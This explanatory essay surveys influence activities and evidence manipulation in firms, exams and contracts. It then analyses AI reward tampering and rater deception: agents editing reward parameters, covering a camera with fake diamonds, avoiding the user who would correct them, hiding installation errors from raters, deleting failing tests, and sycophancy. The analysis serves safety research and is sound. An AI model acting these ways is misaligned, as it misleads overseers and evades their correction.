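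Powell cites IBM as an example of the danger of unified control. In 1984 the company took power away from its personal-computer division in Boca Raton, Florida. The division's head then regularly spent several days a week in Armonk, New York, dealing with internal politics and getting his plans approved, while others handled many of the details in Boca Raton. IBM later changed its reporting structure, which reduced the politicking but also contributed to the loss of its early lead in personal computers.

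Unified control can be better than divided control if one manager cares more about the decisions than the other. Suppose the first manager has a $k$ of 1.2 and the second a $k$ of 1. Giving both decisions to the first reduces the loss from disagreement by 0.1, since the manager who doesn't get his way minds less. This reduction outweighs the extra influence if φ is below about 0.36. If the first manager's $k$ is 1.5, unified control is better up to a φ of about 0.82.

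A more informative signal attracts more influence, as with the employee's record. The next table shows the consequences when $k$ and Δ are 1 for both managers and the prior precision $h$ is 1. Here φ rises only because the signal becomes less noisy. The totals leave out the cost of disagreement, which is the same throughout.

| φ | Cost of misjudging consumers | Influence cost, one manager in control | Influence cost, divided control | Total, one manager in control | Total, divided control |
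|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 1.63 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 1.63 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

With one manager in control, the pair do best with a mediocre signal. A perfect signal leaves them no better off than no signal, because the extra influence activity cancels the benefit of better decisions. This is why a closed-door policy, which keeps the signal out, can help in Powell's model. With divided control, better information always helps in this example.

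The result assumes that a precise signal is as easy to shift as a noisy one, which is often false. Audited sales figures, for example, may be both more accurate than a focus group and harder to distort. With one manager in control, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.75 increases the influence cost from 0.5 to 1.13. But if the better signal were also 2.25 times as costly to shift, the influence cost would stay at 0.5 and the firm would keep the whole benefit of the better information. So before a firm invests in better evidence, it should ask how easily the people affected could distort it.

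Powell's model also leaves out the damage that influence can do to decisions. In the model, the decision maker always corrects for influence by the right amount, so the only loss from influence is wasted time.

### Can influence be useful?

People who want to persuade a boss may first have to find out something useful. Powell acknowledges this but leaves it out of his model. In *On the Value of Influence Activities for Capital Budgeting*, Laux (2005) makes the stronger claim that influence can benefit headquarters even when the effort produces nothing.

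In his model, a division manager wants every project approved because he enjoys running a larger division, especially when its projects are good. He can investigate a project's quality at some cost to himself, but headquarters cannot. Suppose a project is equally likely to earn the firm anything from −$500,000 to +$500,000, and its value to the manager rises in proportion, from nothing for the worst project to $100,000 for the best. If headquarters approves every project, he proposes them all without investigating, and the firm breaks even on average.

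Now suppose headquarters approves a project only after the manager has given presentations and written reports that cost him $50,000 in effort. If he knows how good the project is, he will make this effort only when running the project is worth more than $50,000 to him, which is true of exactly the profitable projects. The firm then earns $125,000 on average. He also has a reason to investigate, because otherwise he might waste his effort on a bad project. Knowing the quality is worth $12,500 to him. If the effort cost him $25,000 or $75,000 instead, knowing the quality would be worth only about $3,100, because it would change his decision less often.

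In this example, the same hurdle both gives the manager the strongest reason to investigate and selects the right projects. When these two goals conflict, headquarters has to compromise. It may set the hurdle so high that the manager abandons some profitable projects, or so low that he pursues some unprofitable ones.

The argument works because headquarters can see the effort and demand a fixed amount of it. A manager who fights for a project reveals that he thinks it is good, as in the signalling models that Stein contrasted with jamming. The argument does not apply to the employee's embellishments, because her manager cannot see them and she would make them whether she was good or bad.

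Influence activities can also benefit headquarters without benefiting everyone. The manager in the example spends effort worth $25,000 on average, which is small because his stake is a tenth of the firm's. If his stake were as large as the firm's, the hurdle would have to be $500,000, and he would spend $250,000 on average to earn the firm $125,000. In the main model, Laux assumes that this effort takes nothing away from the manager's regular job, which is the loss that worried Milgrom and Roberts.

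Laux finds that hurdles remain useful to headquarters even if it can also pay bonuses. Suppose half of all projects are good, and investigating one costs the manager $5,000. Without a hurdle, the firm has to pay him $20,000 for a successful project and $10,000 for proposing nothing to make him investigate. If it didn't pay him for proposing nothing, he would propose everything. A hurdle that costs him $10,000 in effort can replace that payment. The firm then saves $5,000 on average and the manager loses $10,000, so together they are $5,000 worse off.

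Laux argues that the hurdle need not be wasteful, because headquarters can choose a useful task. For example, it might approve a project only if the manager agrees to carry it out himself. His argument is therefore a good reason to make people commit real work to their proposals, but it doesn't justify letting them distort the evidence.

### Evidence from inside firms

Researchers have looked for influence activities mainly in capital budgeting, where divisions compete for headquarters' money. Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes (2024), in *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, sent a questionnaire to the chief financial officers of 992 diversified companies in Western Europe, and 115 replied. The officers reported that wasteful efforts to attract capital and a desire to build empires were particularly common problems. Many also thought that divisions biased their forecasts to get more money.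 Their firms responded by demanding inflated rates of return, tying division managers' pay to the performance of the whole firm and relying on figures that were easy to check.

Yet about 40% of capital spending at these firms did not need headquarters' approval. Hoang and colleagues attribute this to the value of local knowledge, which a firm would lose if headquarters decided everything. The answers date from 2010 and show only what chief financial officers believed. These officers have to turn down requests for money, so they may be quick to see them as politicking.

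Company records provide more direct evidence. *Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2010) uses five years of internal accounts from a conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees and 20 business units. The units asked for more than they needed, and nearly 85% of the time they invested less than their approved budget. This left them with approved spending to use if more money became available.

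Headquarters received eight cash windfalls from selling stakes in outside companies whose business was mostly unrelated to the units'. The average windfall was more than half of the conglomerate's annual cash flow. Investment rose by about 40% on average in the quarters with windfalls, and managers with more power or better connections increased theirs by about 40% more than their peers did. The units had set their budgets before the windfalls, so the plans should already have reflected differences in known investment opportunities. Glaser and colleagues also found no sign that their measures of power were really measuring ability. The study covers only one firm, however, and it measured managers' power and connections rather than the time they spent lobbying, so it is better evidence of distorted decisions than of wasted effort.

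Studies of many firms suggest that the harm from influence activities depends on circumstances. McNeil and Smythe (2009), in *Division Manager Lobbying Power and the Allocation of Capital*, measured lobbying power by factors such as a manager's tenure and board membership. Greater power helped managers compete for capital, and firms with larger differences in power between managers were worth less relative to comparable businesses. Duchin and Sosyura, in *Divisional managers and internal capital markets*, found that managers with social ties to the chief executive received more capital at large American firms. These ties reduced firm value through favouritism where governance was weak, but made investment more efficient where senior executives knew much less than division managers. The gain in efficiency supports the view that influence can carry useful information.

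Headquarters can also rely less on what its managers tell it. In Wulf's (2009) model, from *Influence and inefficiency in the internal capital market*, headquarters receives private reports that managers can distort and noisy public signals that they can't, such as Tobin's Q, the ratio of a business's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Headquarters may commit to giving the private reports too little weight and the public signals too much. This reduces distortion, but the worse use of information is a precautionary influence cost.

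*Internal capital markets and firm-level compensation incentives for division managers* (Wulf, 2002) compared how firms paid their division managers with how they allocated capital. Where more of a manager's incentive pay depended on the whole firm's performance, the division's investment responded less to its own profits. Wulf concludes that firms use pay and capital budgets as substitutes, consistent with a model of influence. The evidence is a correlation, however, and a firm whose divisions depend heavily on one another might have reason to tie pay to firm performance and base investment less on division profits even if nobody lobbied.

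More recent work looks at teams instead of budgets. In *Upward Influencers in Teams*, Cai, Chen and Shin (2025) studied a service company where supervisors, colleagues and subordinates all rated each employee. They classed people as "upward influencers" if supervisors rated them more favourably than colleagues and subordinates did. Teams performed best with a moderate share of such people. Columbia Business School's account of an earlier version puts the best share at 52%. That version covered 578 employees and 473 project teams, and the company assigned people to teams at random, so better teams are unlikely to have attracted more influencers.

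Cai and colleagues found that members of teams with more influencers were less willing to share knowledge and help one another, but that these teams benefited from more of their supervisors' time. The increase was about 20%, according to the University of Toronto's *The costs* (2025), a summary of the research. The pattern was stronger under less experienced managers. One possible reason, based on Powell's formula, is that a manager who knows little beforehand has to rely more on what employees show her.

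The rating gap is an indirect measure of influence. It may reflect flattery, real work on tasks that supervisors notice, or both. In an experiment reported in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2022), Chinese civil servants concentrated some of their effort on such tasks.

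## Manipulation that the evaluator cannot undo

Powell's decision maker, like the manager in the basic jamming game, can correct for manipulation because everyone with the same job finds it equally easy. In most offices, some people write glowing accounts of their own work with little effort, while others find it hard or have scruples about it. The manager then cannot tell whether an impressive record comes from a good employee or from one who is more able or willing to write such accounts.

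### When some people are better at gaming than others

Suppose that adding $m$ to her record costs an employee $m^2/(2\gamma)$, where γ is her gaming ability. She then adds $m=\gamma b\varphi$. The employee in the earlier examples had a γ of 1. Now suppose γ varies between employees with standard deviation σ, unrelated to their quality, and the manager cannot see it. The manager can still subtract the average amount of gaming, but the differences in gaming between employees stay in the records.

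Records now vary for three reasons. Quality and luck each contribute a variance of 1, as before, and gaming contributes $b^2\sigma^2\varphi^2$. If the manager's estimate rises in a straight line with the record, the best weight is quality's share of the total variance:

$$\varphi=\frac{1}{2+b^2\sigma^2\varphi^2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \varphi\,(2+b^2\sigma^2\varphi^2)=1.$$

The weight φ appears on both sides because it determines how much people game the record, which in turn determines how much weight the manager should give it. After the manager reads the record, a fraction 1 − φ of the original uncertainty about quality remains.

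| bσ | Best weight φ | Uncertainty left, 1 − φ | Share of variation in records due to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.453 | 0.547 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.385 | 0.615 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.295 | 0.705 | 41% |

In the basic game, a higher stake wasted more effort but did not make the manager's estimate less accurate. Here it also makes the record less informative about quality. When bσ reaches 3, gaming accounts for as much of the variation in records as quality does, and above 3, records reflect differences in the ability to game more than differences in quality.

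Suppose half the employees refuse to touch their records (γ = 0) and the other half have a γ of 2, so that the average and σ are both 1. At a stake of 2, or $20,000 for each unit of the manager's good opinion, the second group adds 1.54 to their records. The manager subtracts the average, 0.77, from everyone's record. The honest employees then look 0.30 worse than they are, which costs each of them about $5,900. The others look 0.30 better than they are, but the effort of embellishing cancels out this gain.

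*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) establishes this result for a much wider class of cases. In its model, agents differ in gaming ability and in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging. As the stakes rise, behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Observers can therefore harm one another by using the same evidence. Suppose landlords start to check the credit scores that lenders already use, and this doubles the stake for borrowers. If bσ goes from 2 to 4, the lenders' remaining uncertainty rises from 0.615 to 0.705, although the lenders have changed nothing.

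Studying fresh data may not let an evaluator fully recover from manipulation. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) models cases such as a search engine that ranks websites by their text. The model has no random noise, so before anyone games the ranking, the text reveals a site's relevance perfectly and the best weight on it is 1. Once sites respond to that weight, the best weight on the new data is 0.5 (if relevance and gaming ability vary equally). Sites have less reason to game a weight of 0.5, so the best weight rises to 0.8 in the next round of data, then falls to 0.61 in the one after. It eventually settles at about 0.68. The search engine is then making the best use of the data it gets, but 32% of its original uncertainty remains, all of it because of gaming.

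The damage from manipulation depends on how the ability to game a signal relates to quality. In ordinary signalling models, better people can send a high signal more easily, so an evaluator can infer quality from the signal even when the stakes are high. Manipulation is more dangerous when worse people are better at gaming the signal. For example, online sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, so if a platform relied too heavily on reviews, high ratings could indicate worse goods.

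Making the record harder to game may not reduce gaming. According to *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026), a partial improvement to a measure can increase gaming if gaming already accounts for most of the variation in it. In the linear model, suppose bσ is 12, so that φ is only 1/6, and the firm introduces checks that halve what each unit of embellishing effort adds to the record. The manager now has reason to trust the record more, and φ doubles to 1/3. This exactly offsets the smaller effect of each unit of effort, so people embellish as hard as before. If the checks had reduced that effect by only 30%, people would have embellished slightly harder. The manager's estimates improve in both cases, so the checks may still be worth having.

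Gans and Kominers find that this problem arises when evaluations set prices, such as wages or credit terms. It doesn't arise when a fixed number of places go to the top-ranked candidates, because trusting the measure more doesn't change anyone's rank.

### When gaming ability is worth knowing about

Brazil's university entrance exam provides a test of these ideas, and its scores became more informative when the stakes rose. From 2009 to 2017, Brazil's federal universities switched at different times from their own admission tests to a national exam, the ENEM. Many final-year pupils already took the ENEM because the government used it to compare schools. The exam mattered little to pupils in states whose federal universities had not yet switched, but elsewhere it determined who could enter the most selective universities. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compared how scores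 changed across states as the universities switched.

When the stakes rose, the gap in average scores between private and public school pupils widened by roughly 10%. The increase was especially large at private schools that focused on exam preparation, as one would expect if wealthier pupils were better placed to game the exam. Yet the correlation between scores and success at university, measured by whether students stayed and graduated, rose by 10% to 30%. It also rose among students on the same degree courses, so the improvement did not come merely from high scorers getting into better universities. The earnings data were from too early in people's careers to show whether scores also became better at predicting earnings.

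Reyes and colleagues suggest that what the theory calls gaming ability can include a capacity to learn and a willingness to work, both of which universities want. Private school pupils improved on a wide range of questions, with the largest gains in the skills that best predicted success at university. Some pupils may also have made little effort when nothing depended on the result, which would make their low-stakes scores a poor measure of their ability.

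This is consistent with the muddling result, which concerns how much a signal reveals about the natural action. Frankel and Kartik also note that their advice can reverse if the evaluator cares enough about gaming ability. But the Brazilian evidence means we can't infer that a score has become less useful just because the stakes are high and people prepare heavily. Its usefulness depends on whether people raise the score by learning something or by changing the evidence.

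### Contracts that leave room for falsification

So far the evaluator has only chosen how to read the evidence. A contract can also set the payment for each result in advance, and the parties might try to write one that gives nobody a reason to falsify anything. *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) examines this possibility. In its model, one party dislikes risk and has an uncertain income, and the other does not mind risk and can offer insurance. Both can see the income, but the first party can falsify it at a cost.

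For a broad class of falsification costs, the best contract that rules out falsification sets a payment that stays constant up to some level of income, then rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar. This limits the gain from falsifying income, but the contract also shares risk imperfectly. Lacker and Weinberg therefore find that the best contract overall may involve some falsification.

For example, suppose a farmer hands over a share α of his reported harvest in return for a fixed sum. Bearing all the risk himself would be as bad for him as losing $2,000, and sharing reduces this cost to $2,000 × (1 − α)². Hiding $h$ thousand dollars' worth of crops costs him $h^2/2$ thousand dollars in trouble, so he hides α thousand dollars' worth.

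If α is zero, the farmer hides nothing but bears the full $2,000 cost of risk. If α is 0.8, he hides $800 worth of crops at a cost of $320, and the remaining risk costs him $80, for a total of $400. Full insurance would remove the risk, but he would hide $1,000 worth at a cost of $500. The best share is 0.8, where the total cost is lowest. The other party expects him to hide crops and pays a smaller fixed sum, so nobody is deceived. Both prefer this arrangement to setting α at zero, the only way to keep him from hiding anything.

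In the farmer's case, the fixed sum lets the two parties split the cost of falsification. A regulator who designs a test alone may have no reason to care what falsification costs the other side. In *Test Design Under Falsification*, Skreta and Perez-Richet study an evaluator who must accept or reject someone based on a test whose inputs that person can secretly falsify. A carmaker might, for instance, fit a device that lowers emissions only during inspections. When quality can take many values, the test that serves the evaluator best involves falsification, possibly at a large cost to the person tested. The best test that is immune to falsification leaves that person better off but is also inefficient.

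### Workers who tell the manager what the manager thinks

A firm often has nothing to check a worker's report against except the manager's opinion. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that this gives workers a reason to conform. The firm wants a worker to research a question carefully, but the worker won't make the effort unless rewarded for doing it well. If the manager has also looked into the question, careful research should bring the worker's answer closer to the manager's, so the firm can reward agreement. But then the worker does best by predicting the manager's opinion, and research is only one way to do that.

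Suppose the manager and the worker each estimate a project's value. Neither has a prior view, and their errors are independent, each with a variance of 1. The worker also has a hint of the manager's estimate, which has its own error with a variance of 2. If the firm pays the worker according to how close his report is to the manager's estimate, his best report is the average of his own estimate and the hint.

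The manager can try to correct for this by doubling the report and subtracting the manager's own opinion. This leaves the worker's finding plus the error in the hint he heard, and the manager cannot remove that error without knowing exactly what the worker heard.

| What the worker reports | Variance of the manager's final error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| His own finding | 0.50 |
| The average of his finding and the hint | 0.75 |
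| The manager's opinion, which he knows exactly | 1.00 |

Conformity wastes half the value of the worker's research in this example, and all of it if he knows exactly what the manager thinks. If he had no hint of the manager's opinion, his best prediction of it would be his own honest finding, and the pay rule would work as the firm intended. A manager who keeps quiet until the worker reports therefore learns more.

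Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay. A worker on a fixed wage has no reason to flatter the manager's judgement, but he also has less reason to do the research. This problem with incentive pay arises even if workers don't mind risk, and it makes firms likely to centralise more of their decisions.

Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that the firm can secure both effort and honesty with what they call an integrity contract. In the example above, the firm could ask the worker for his finding and his hint separately, and pay him according to how well a weighted average of the two predicts the manager's opinion. He would then gain nothing by lying about either. But the firm would have to know how reliable each one was to weight them correctly, and the worker would have to admit that he had been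 guessing what the manager wanted to hear. The yes-man problem is thus partly a result of crude pay rules, which are common. Sycophancy in AI systems, where a model tells users what they already believe, is a closely related problem.

### Teachers who changed the answers

The Chicago public schools provide unusually good evidence of agents corrupting a score directly. Each May, pupils took a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics. School staff then "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, which gave them an easy opportunity to change answers. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for signs of tampering in the answers to every question from pupils in the third to seventh grades between 1993 and 2000.

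Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs that a teacher had changed pupils' answers. The pupils' scores should jump that year and then rise little or even fall the next, because the pupils have learned nothing extra. The answer sheets may also contain odd patterns, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either sign can occur by chance, and in most classrooms the two were only weakly related. But among the classrooms with the most suspicious answers, a far higher proportion had a sharp jump and reversal in scores than that weak relationship predicted. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating.

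They estimated that staff cheated on at least one part of the test in 4–5% of classrooms each year, with a range of 3.4% to 5.6% depending on the thresholds they set. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed most moderate cheating. They tested the method by altering answer sheets themselves. When they changed three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it detected the cheating only 4% of the time. Even when they changed six answers for half the class, it missed the cheating in more than 40% of trials. Good teaching that produced similar gains was flagged as cheating only 2% of the time.

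*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes the strongest support for the method. In spring 2002, the school system let Jacob and Levitt choose more than 100 classrooms to be retested under supervision a few weeks after the first test. The table shows how much reading scores had risen since the previous year on each test.

| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Gain on the supervised retest |
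|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers but no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

An ordinary score can be corrupt too. The teachers of the classrooms in the second row seem to have cheated to hide poor results, and nobody looking at the scores alone would have noticed.

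Interpretive adjustment would have helped little here. If 5% of classes each gained 14 points by cheating, the average inflation would be 0.7 points. Subtracting that from every class would leave the cheating classes 13.3 points too high and the honest classes 0.7 points too low. Chicago could do better only because it had other evidence about who had cheated. Part of that evidence, the following year's scores, arrived too late for decisions about the current year. The supervised retest was quicker but required a second exam.

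Cheating also increased when low scores had consequences. From 1996, the school system put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it began holding back low-scoring pupils in certain grades. In classrooms with weak results, each policy raised the rate of cheating on a given part of the test by about half a percentage point or more, from a base of 1.1%. Classrooms with strong results, which had little to fear from either policy, showed no significant change. The incentives for teachers were mild, since the system closed no elementary school on probation during the period and did not tie teachers' pay to the scores. The teachers who cheated concentrated on pupils somewhat below the national average, who could pass the cutoff with a few extra correct answers.

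Teachers were also less likely to cheat when cheating was harder. Cheating was 65% less likely in classrooms that mixed two grades, where a teacher would have needed two sets of correct answers. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat than those who swapped classes for the exam.

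## Reward tampering and the manipulation of raters

The Chicago teachers who changed their pupils' answers falsified the evidence without altering the marking scheme. An AI system can likewise give false inputs to whatever computes its reward, and it may also be able to change how the reward is computed. Everitt and colleagues' definition of reward tampering covers both.

An agent's observed reward is the number it receives, as distinct from the reward that would encourage the intended task. The observed reward comes from a reward process, which consists of a reward function (usually a computer program), the data that function takes in, and often a way for people to update the function. An agent tampers with its reward when it influences this process inappropriately.

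| What the agent interferes with | Example | Equivalent with a human rater |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function or its output | A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets players run any code they like by making certain moves, so an agent could set its own score | Changing what the rater wants |
| The feedback that trains or updates the function | A robot that receives wireless updates from its maker writes its own update, which always gives the maximum reward | Influencing the ratings that train a reward model |
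| The function's inputs | A self-driving car finds a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving | Hiding an error message from the rater |

The Super Mario bug is real, but the robot and the car are hypothetical. Everitt and colleagues call the first two kinds reward function tampering because both change the function the agent ends up with.

### What makes influence inappropriate

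Agents often influence their reward process legitimately. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, and an assistant that asks for a correction changes its own reward function. Everitt and colleagues distinguish such cases from tampering by considering the designers' assumptions. Designers assume that certain conditions will hold, typically that the agent leaves the source code and the feedback alone, and that under these conditions the reward function will match the intended one, at least eventually. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences it by making one of these conditions fail. It tampers with the function's inputs if it changes how they relate to the facts that matter for the task by more than the designers intended to allow. An agent may have a reason to tamper because breaking a condition may earn it more reward than doing the task.

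Even a complete record of an agent's actions isn't enough to determine whether it tampered. Someone also has to specify which part of the environment is the reward function and which conditions the designers relied on. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test. This is tampering if the designers assumed that the tests would stay fixed, but it may be part of the job if they asked the agent to clear out obsolete tests. Tampering is hard to identify when the designers' assumptions are unclear, and they may never have written them down.

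### The rocks and diamonds gridworld

Everitt and colleagues illustrate their definition with an agent that moves around a small grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its task is to gather diamonds. At each time step its observed reward is

$$R=\theta_d\times(\text{diamonds in the goal})+\theta_r\times(\text{rocks in the goal}).$$

The designers want $\theta_d=1$ and $\theta_r=-1$, but the program starts with the values swapped, so it rewards rocks. The grid also contains a user, who corrects both values if the agent visits. Two other squares represent the values, and stepping on one flips its value between −1 and 1. The designers rely on the agent not to walk around the user or step on those two squares.

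The grid has one diamond and two rocks. If the goal area has room for all three, the agent's main options are as follows.

| What the agent does | $\theta_d$ | $\theta_r$ | What it pushes into the goal | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user | 1 | −1 | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user | −1 | 1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Avoids the user and flips $\theta_d$ | 1 | 1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |

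A standard agent, which maximises observed reward, sets both values to 1 and collects everything. The detour is worthwhile if the episode is long enough. If the agent forgoes a reward of 2 for six steps while it flips the value and fetches the diamond, it makes up the loss after 12 steps at a reward of 3. A correction from the user wouldn't stop it, because it could flip $\theta_r$ back afterwards. The second row also counts as tampering, although the agent changes nothing and only avoids the person who would correct it.

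In another version, the agent and the reward function share a camera that shows four squares. The agent can cover the view with fake diamonds, like pictures taped to the lens, then go to the goal area and collect the maximum reward without moving the real diamond. Covering the view also blinds the agent, which gives it some reason to keep the lens clear. It would not have this reason if the reward function had its own camera.

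Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this second version is also a kind of gaming, since the reward function works as designed but receives false inputs. They count it as tampering because the agent changed how the inputs relate to the facts. An agent that found a real arrangement of rocks that the function overvalued would be gaming the function without tampering.

### What a causal diagram can show

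A causal influence diagram shows the agent's actions, the state of the world and the rewards as nodes, with arrows from causes to effects. The gridworld's diagram has two kinds of path from an action to a later reward. One runs through the positions of the rocks and diamonds, which is how the designers want the agent to earn its reward. The other, the tampering path, runs through the values $\theta_d$ and $\theta_r$.

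An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if, in a causal diagram of its situation, that thing lies on a path from its action to its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a single decision. It also proves that if such a path exists, at least one set of probabilities and payoffs that fits the diagram gives the agent an incentive to control that thing to get reward.

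A diagram can rule out an incentive, but it can't show that one exists or how strong it is. If the reward function gave the maximum reward in every state, the diagram would still contain the tampering path, but the agent would gain nothing by tampering. We know the gridworld agent has an incentive to tamper only because we calculated that tampering gives it more reward, 3 rather than 1. Designers can also use these diagrams to look for agents without a tampering path.

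### Where human raters fit in

Rater manipulation means changing what a human rater sees, believes or wants so that she gives higher scores. The type of tampering depends on which part of the process we call the reward function. If it is the rater, hiding a failure from her is input tampering and changing what she wants is function tampering. If her ratings train a reward model, both actions also tamper with the feedback used to train it.

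*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by measuring corruption directly, as the difference between the true feedback and the feedback the agent receives. For a personal assistant, the paper takes the true feedback to be what the user's idealised preferences would imply before any manipulation, so corruption includes both false beliefs and altered preferences. However, nobody can observe idealised preferences, so this definition doesn't provide a way to measure corruption in real people.

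The risk of manipulation also depends on when developers collect ratings. If they collect all the ratings first and then freeze the reward model, raters never see the answers that the system writes during reinforcement learning, so those answers cannot manipulate them. The answers can still earn reward from raters' earlier mistakes, which the reward model has learned. If developers keep collecting ratings on new answers, training can favour answers that mislead the raters.

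### A rater who sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when raters see only part of an agent's work. In their model, the rater sees a log, forms a belief about what the agent did, and prefers the log that suggests more valuable behaviour. Standard training ignores the difference between the log and what the agent did. With enough comparisons, it therefore produces an agent that maximises how good its work looks to the rater.

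In one of their examples, an agent can try to install software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −4, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0, and the installation works half the time. A success always appears in the log. If the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance it never tried, so she values an empty log at −1.2.

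| What the agent does | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors visible | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 0 | 2.4 |
| Does not try | 0 | −1.2 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. A more suspicious rater would prevent this. If she puts the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds, silence looks worse to her than an error message, and installing openly gets the higher score.

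Suspicion also has a downside, as a second example shows. In it, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long, verbose log. Suppose the installation works 90% of the time, and that a quiet success is worth 6, a success with a verbose log 5, a failure −4 and no attempt 0. A rater who sees a silent log has to guess whether the agent succeeded or never tried.

| What the agent does | True value | Value to a rater who thinks silence means success 20% of the time | Value to a rater who thinks so 90% of the time |
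|---|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | 5.0 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| Installs with a verbose log | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Does not try | 0 | 1.2 | 5.4 |

A distrustful rater gets a cluttered log, while nothing is installed for a trusting one. A quiet installation doesn't look best at any level of trust, because doing nothing always leaves the log silent, while trying to install sometimes leaves an error.

Lang and colleagues call the two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. To define them, let $J$ be the average true value of an agent's behaviour and $J_{obs}$ its average value to the rater. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which she overrates what happened, counting zero when she does not, and $E^-$ the average amount by which she underrates it. Then

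$$J_{obs}=J+E^+-E^-.$$

An agent shows deceptive inflation if both $E^+$ and $J_{obs}$ are higher than under the truly best behaviour. It shows overjustification if both $E^-$ and $J$ are lower than under that behaviour, meaning that it gives up too much true value to correct the rater's pessimism. In the first example, hiding errors raises $E^+$ from 0 to 2.4. In the second, the verbose log cuts $E^-$ from 4.3 to 0 but lowers true value by 0.9. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

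Their main theorem is that if training settles on behaviour that is not truly best, while the best behaviour does not look best to the rater, the agent must show at least one of these failures. The proof follows from the equation. Compared with the best behaviour, the agent's $J_{obs}$ is higher and its $J$ is lower, so $E^+-E^-$ must be higher, which requires a higher $E^+$ or a lower $E^-$. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a log fully determined by events.

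The rater would make no error if she knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly. In the first example, she would know that a silent log meant a hidden failure and would value it at −6. This interpretive adjustment protects her estimate, as it did in the basic jamming game. Lang and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic. They also leave out agents that tell the rater what they have done, such as an AI asset manager that assures its client a shrinking fund is growing.

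### What later work has added

If developers knew what a rater believed, they could attribute her score to the behaviour she thought she saw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea with the example of a simulated robot hand. Raters watching the hand on video sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Developers who know that a rater made this mistake can infer from her high score that she values grasping, and reward grasping instead of hovering.

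This works fully only if the rater's beliefs vary enough to separate the things she cares about. If she always believes that a clean log comes with a working program, no one can tell from her scores how much she values each. Lang and colleagues had found a similar limit in their simulations. Taking the rater's beliefs into account produced the best behaviour in three of four settings, but in the fourth the agent went on hiding errors. A successful installation left the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the ratings gave no way to value the two separately.

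Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that inferior behaviour can look best only if the evaluator's error favours it by at least as much as it loses in true value. In the first installation example, hiding errors loses 1 in true value but gains 2.4 from the rater's error. Li, Liu and colleagues add a monitor that reads the full record, so that expected penalties for deception can outweigh the gain from the evaluator's error.

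*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that an assistant that shares a person's goals can still have reasons to interfere with what she sees, even though this destroys useful information. It may have information she lacks and no better way to convey it, or it may use her reactions to learn her preferences. Interference alone therefore does not prove that an assistant's aims differ from the person's.

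### Exploiting a mistake and causing one

An agent can also profit from a rater's mistake that it did not cause. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their agent answers questions, and an evaluator gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's own best guess and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, given what the agent can observe, its most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth.

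Suppose a reviewer misses one kind of bug 90% of the time, and the agent recognises such a bug in a program. The agent's expected reward is 0.9 if it calls the program correct and 0.1 if it calls the program faulty. If the reviewer instead made random errors on 20% of all programs, the expected reward would be 0.8 for an honest report and 0.2 for a false one, so the errors would lower the reward for honesty without giving the agent a reason to lie.

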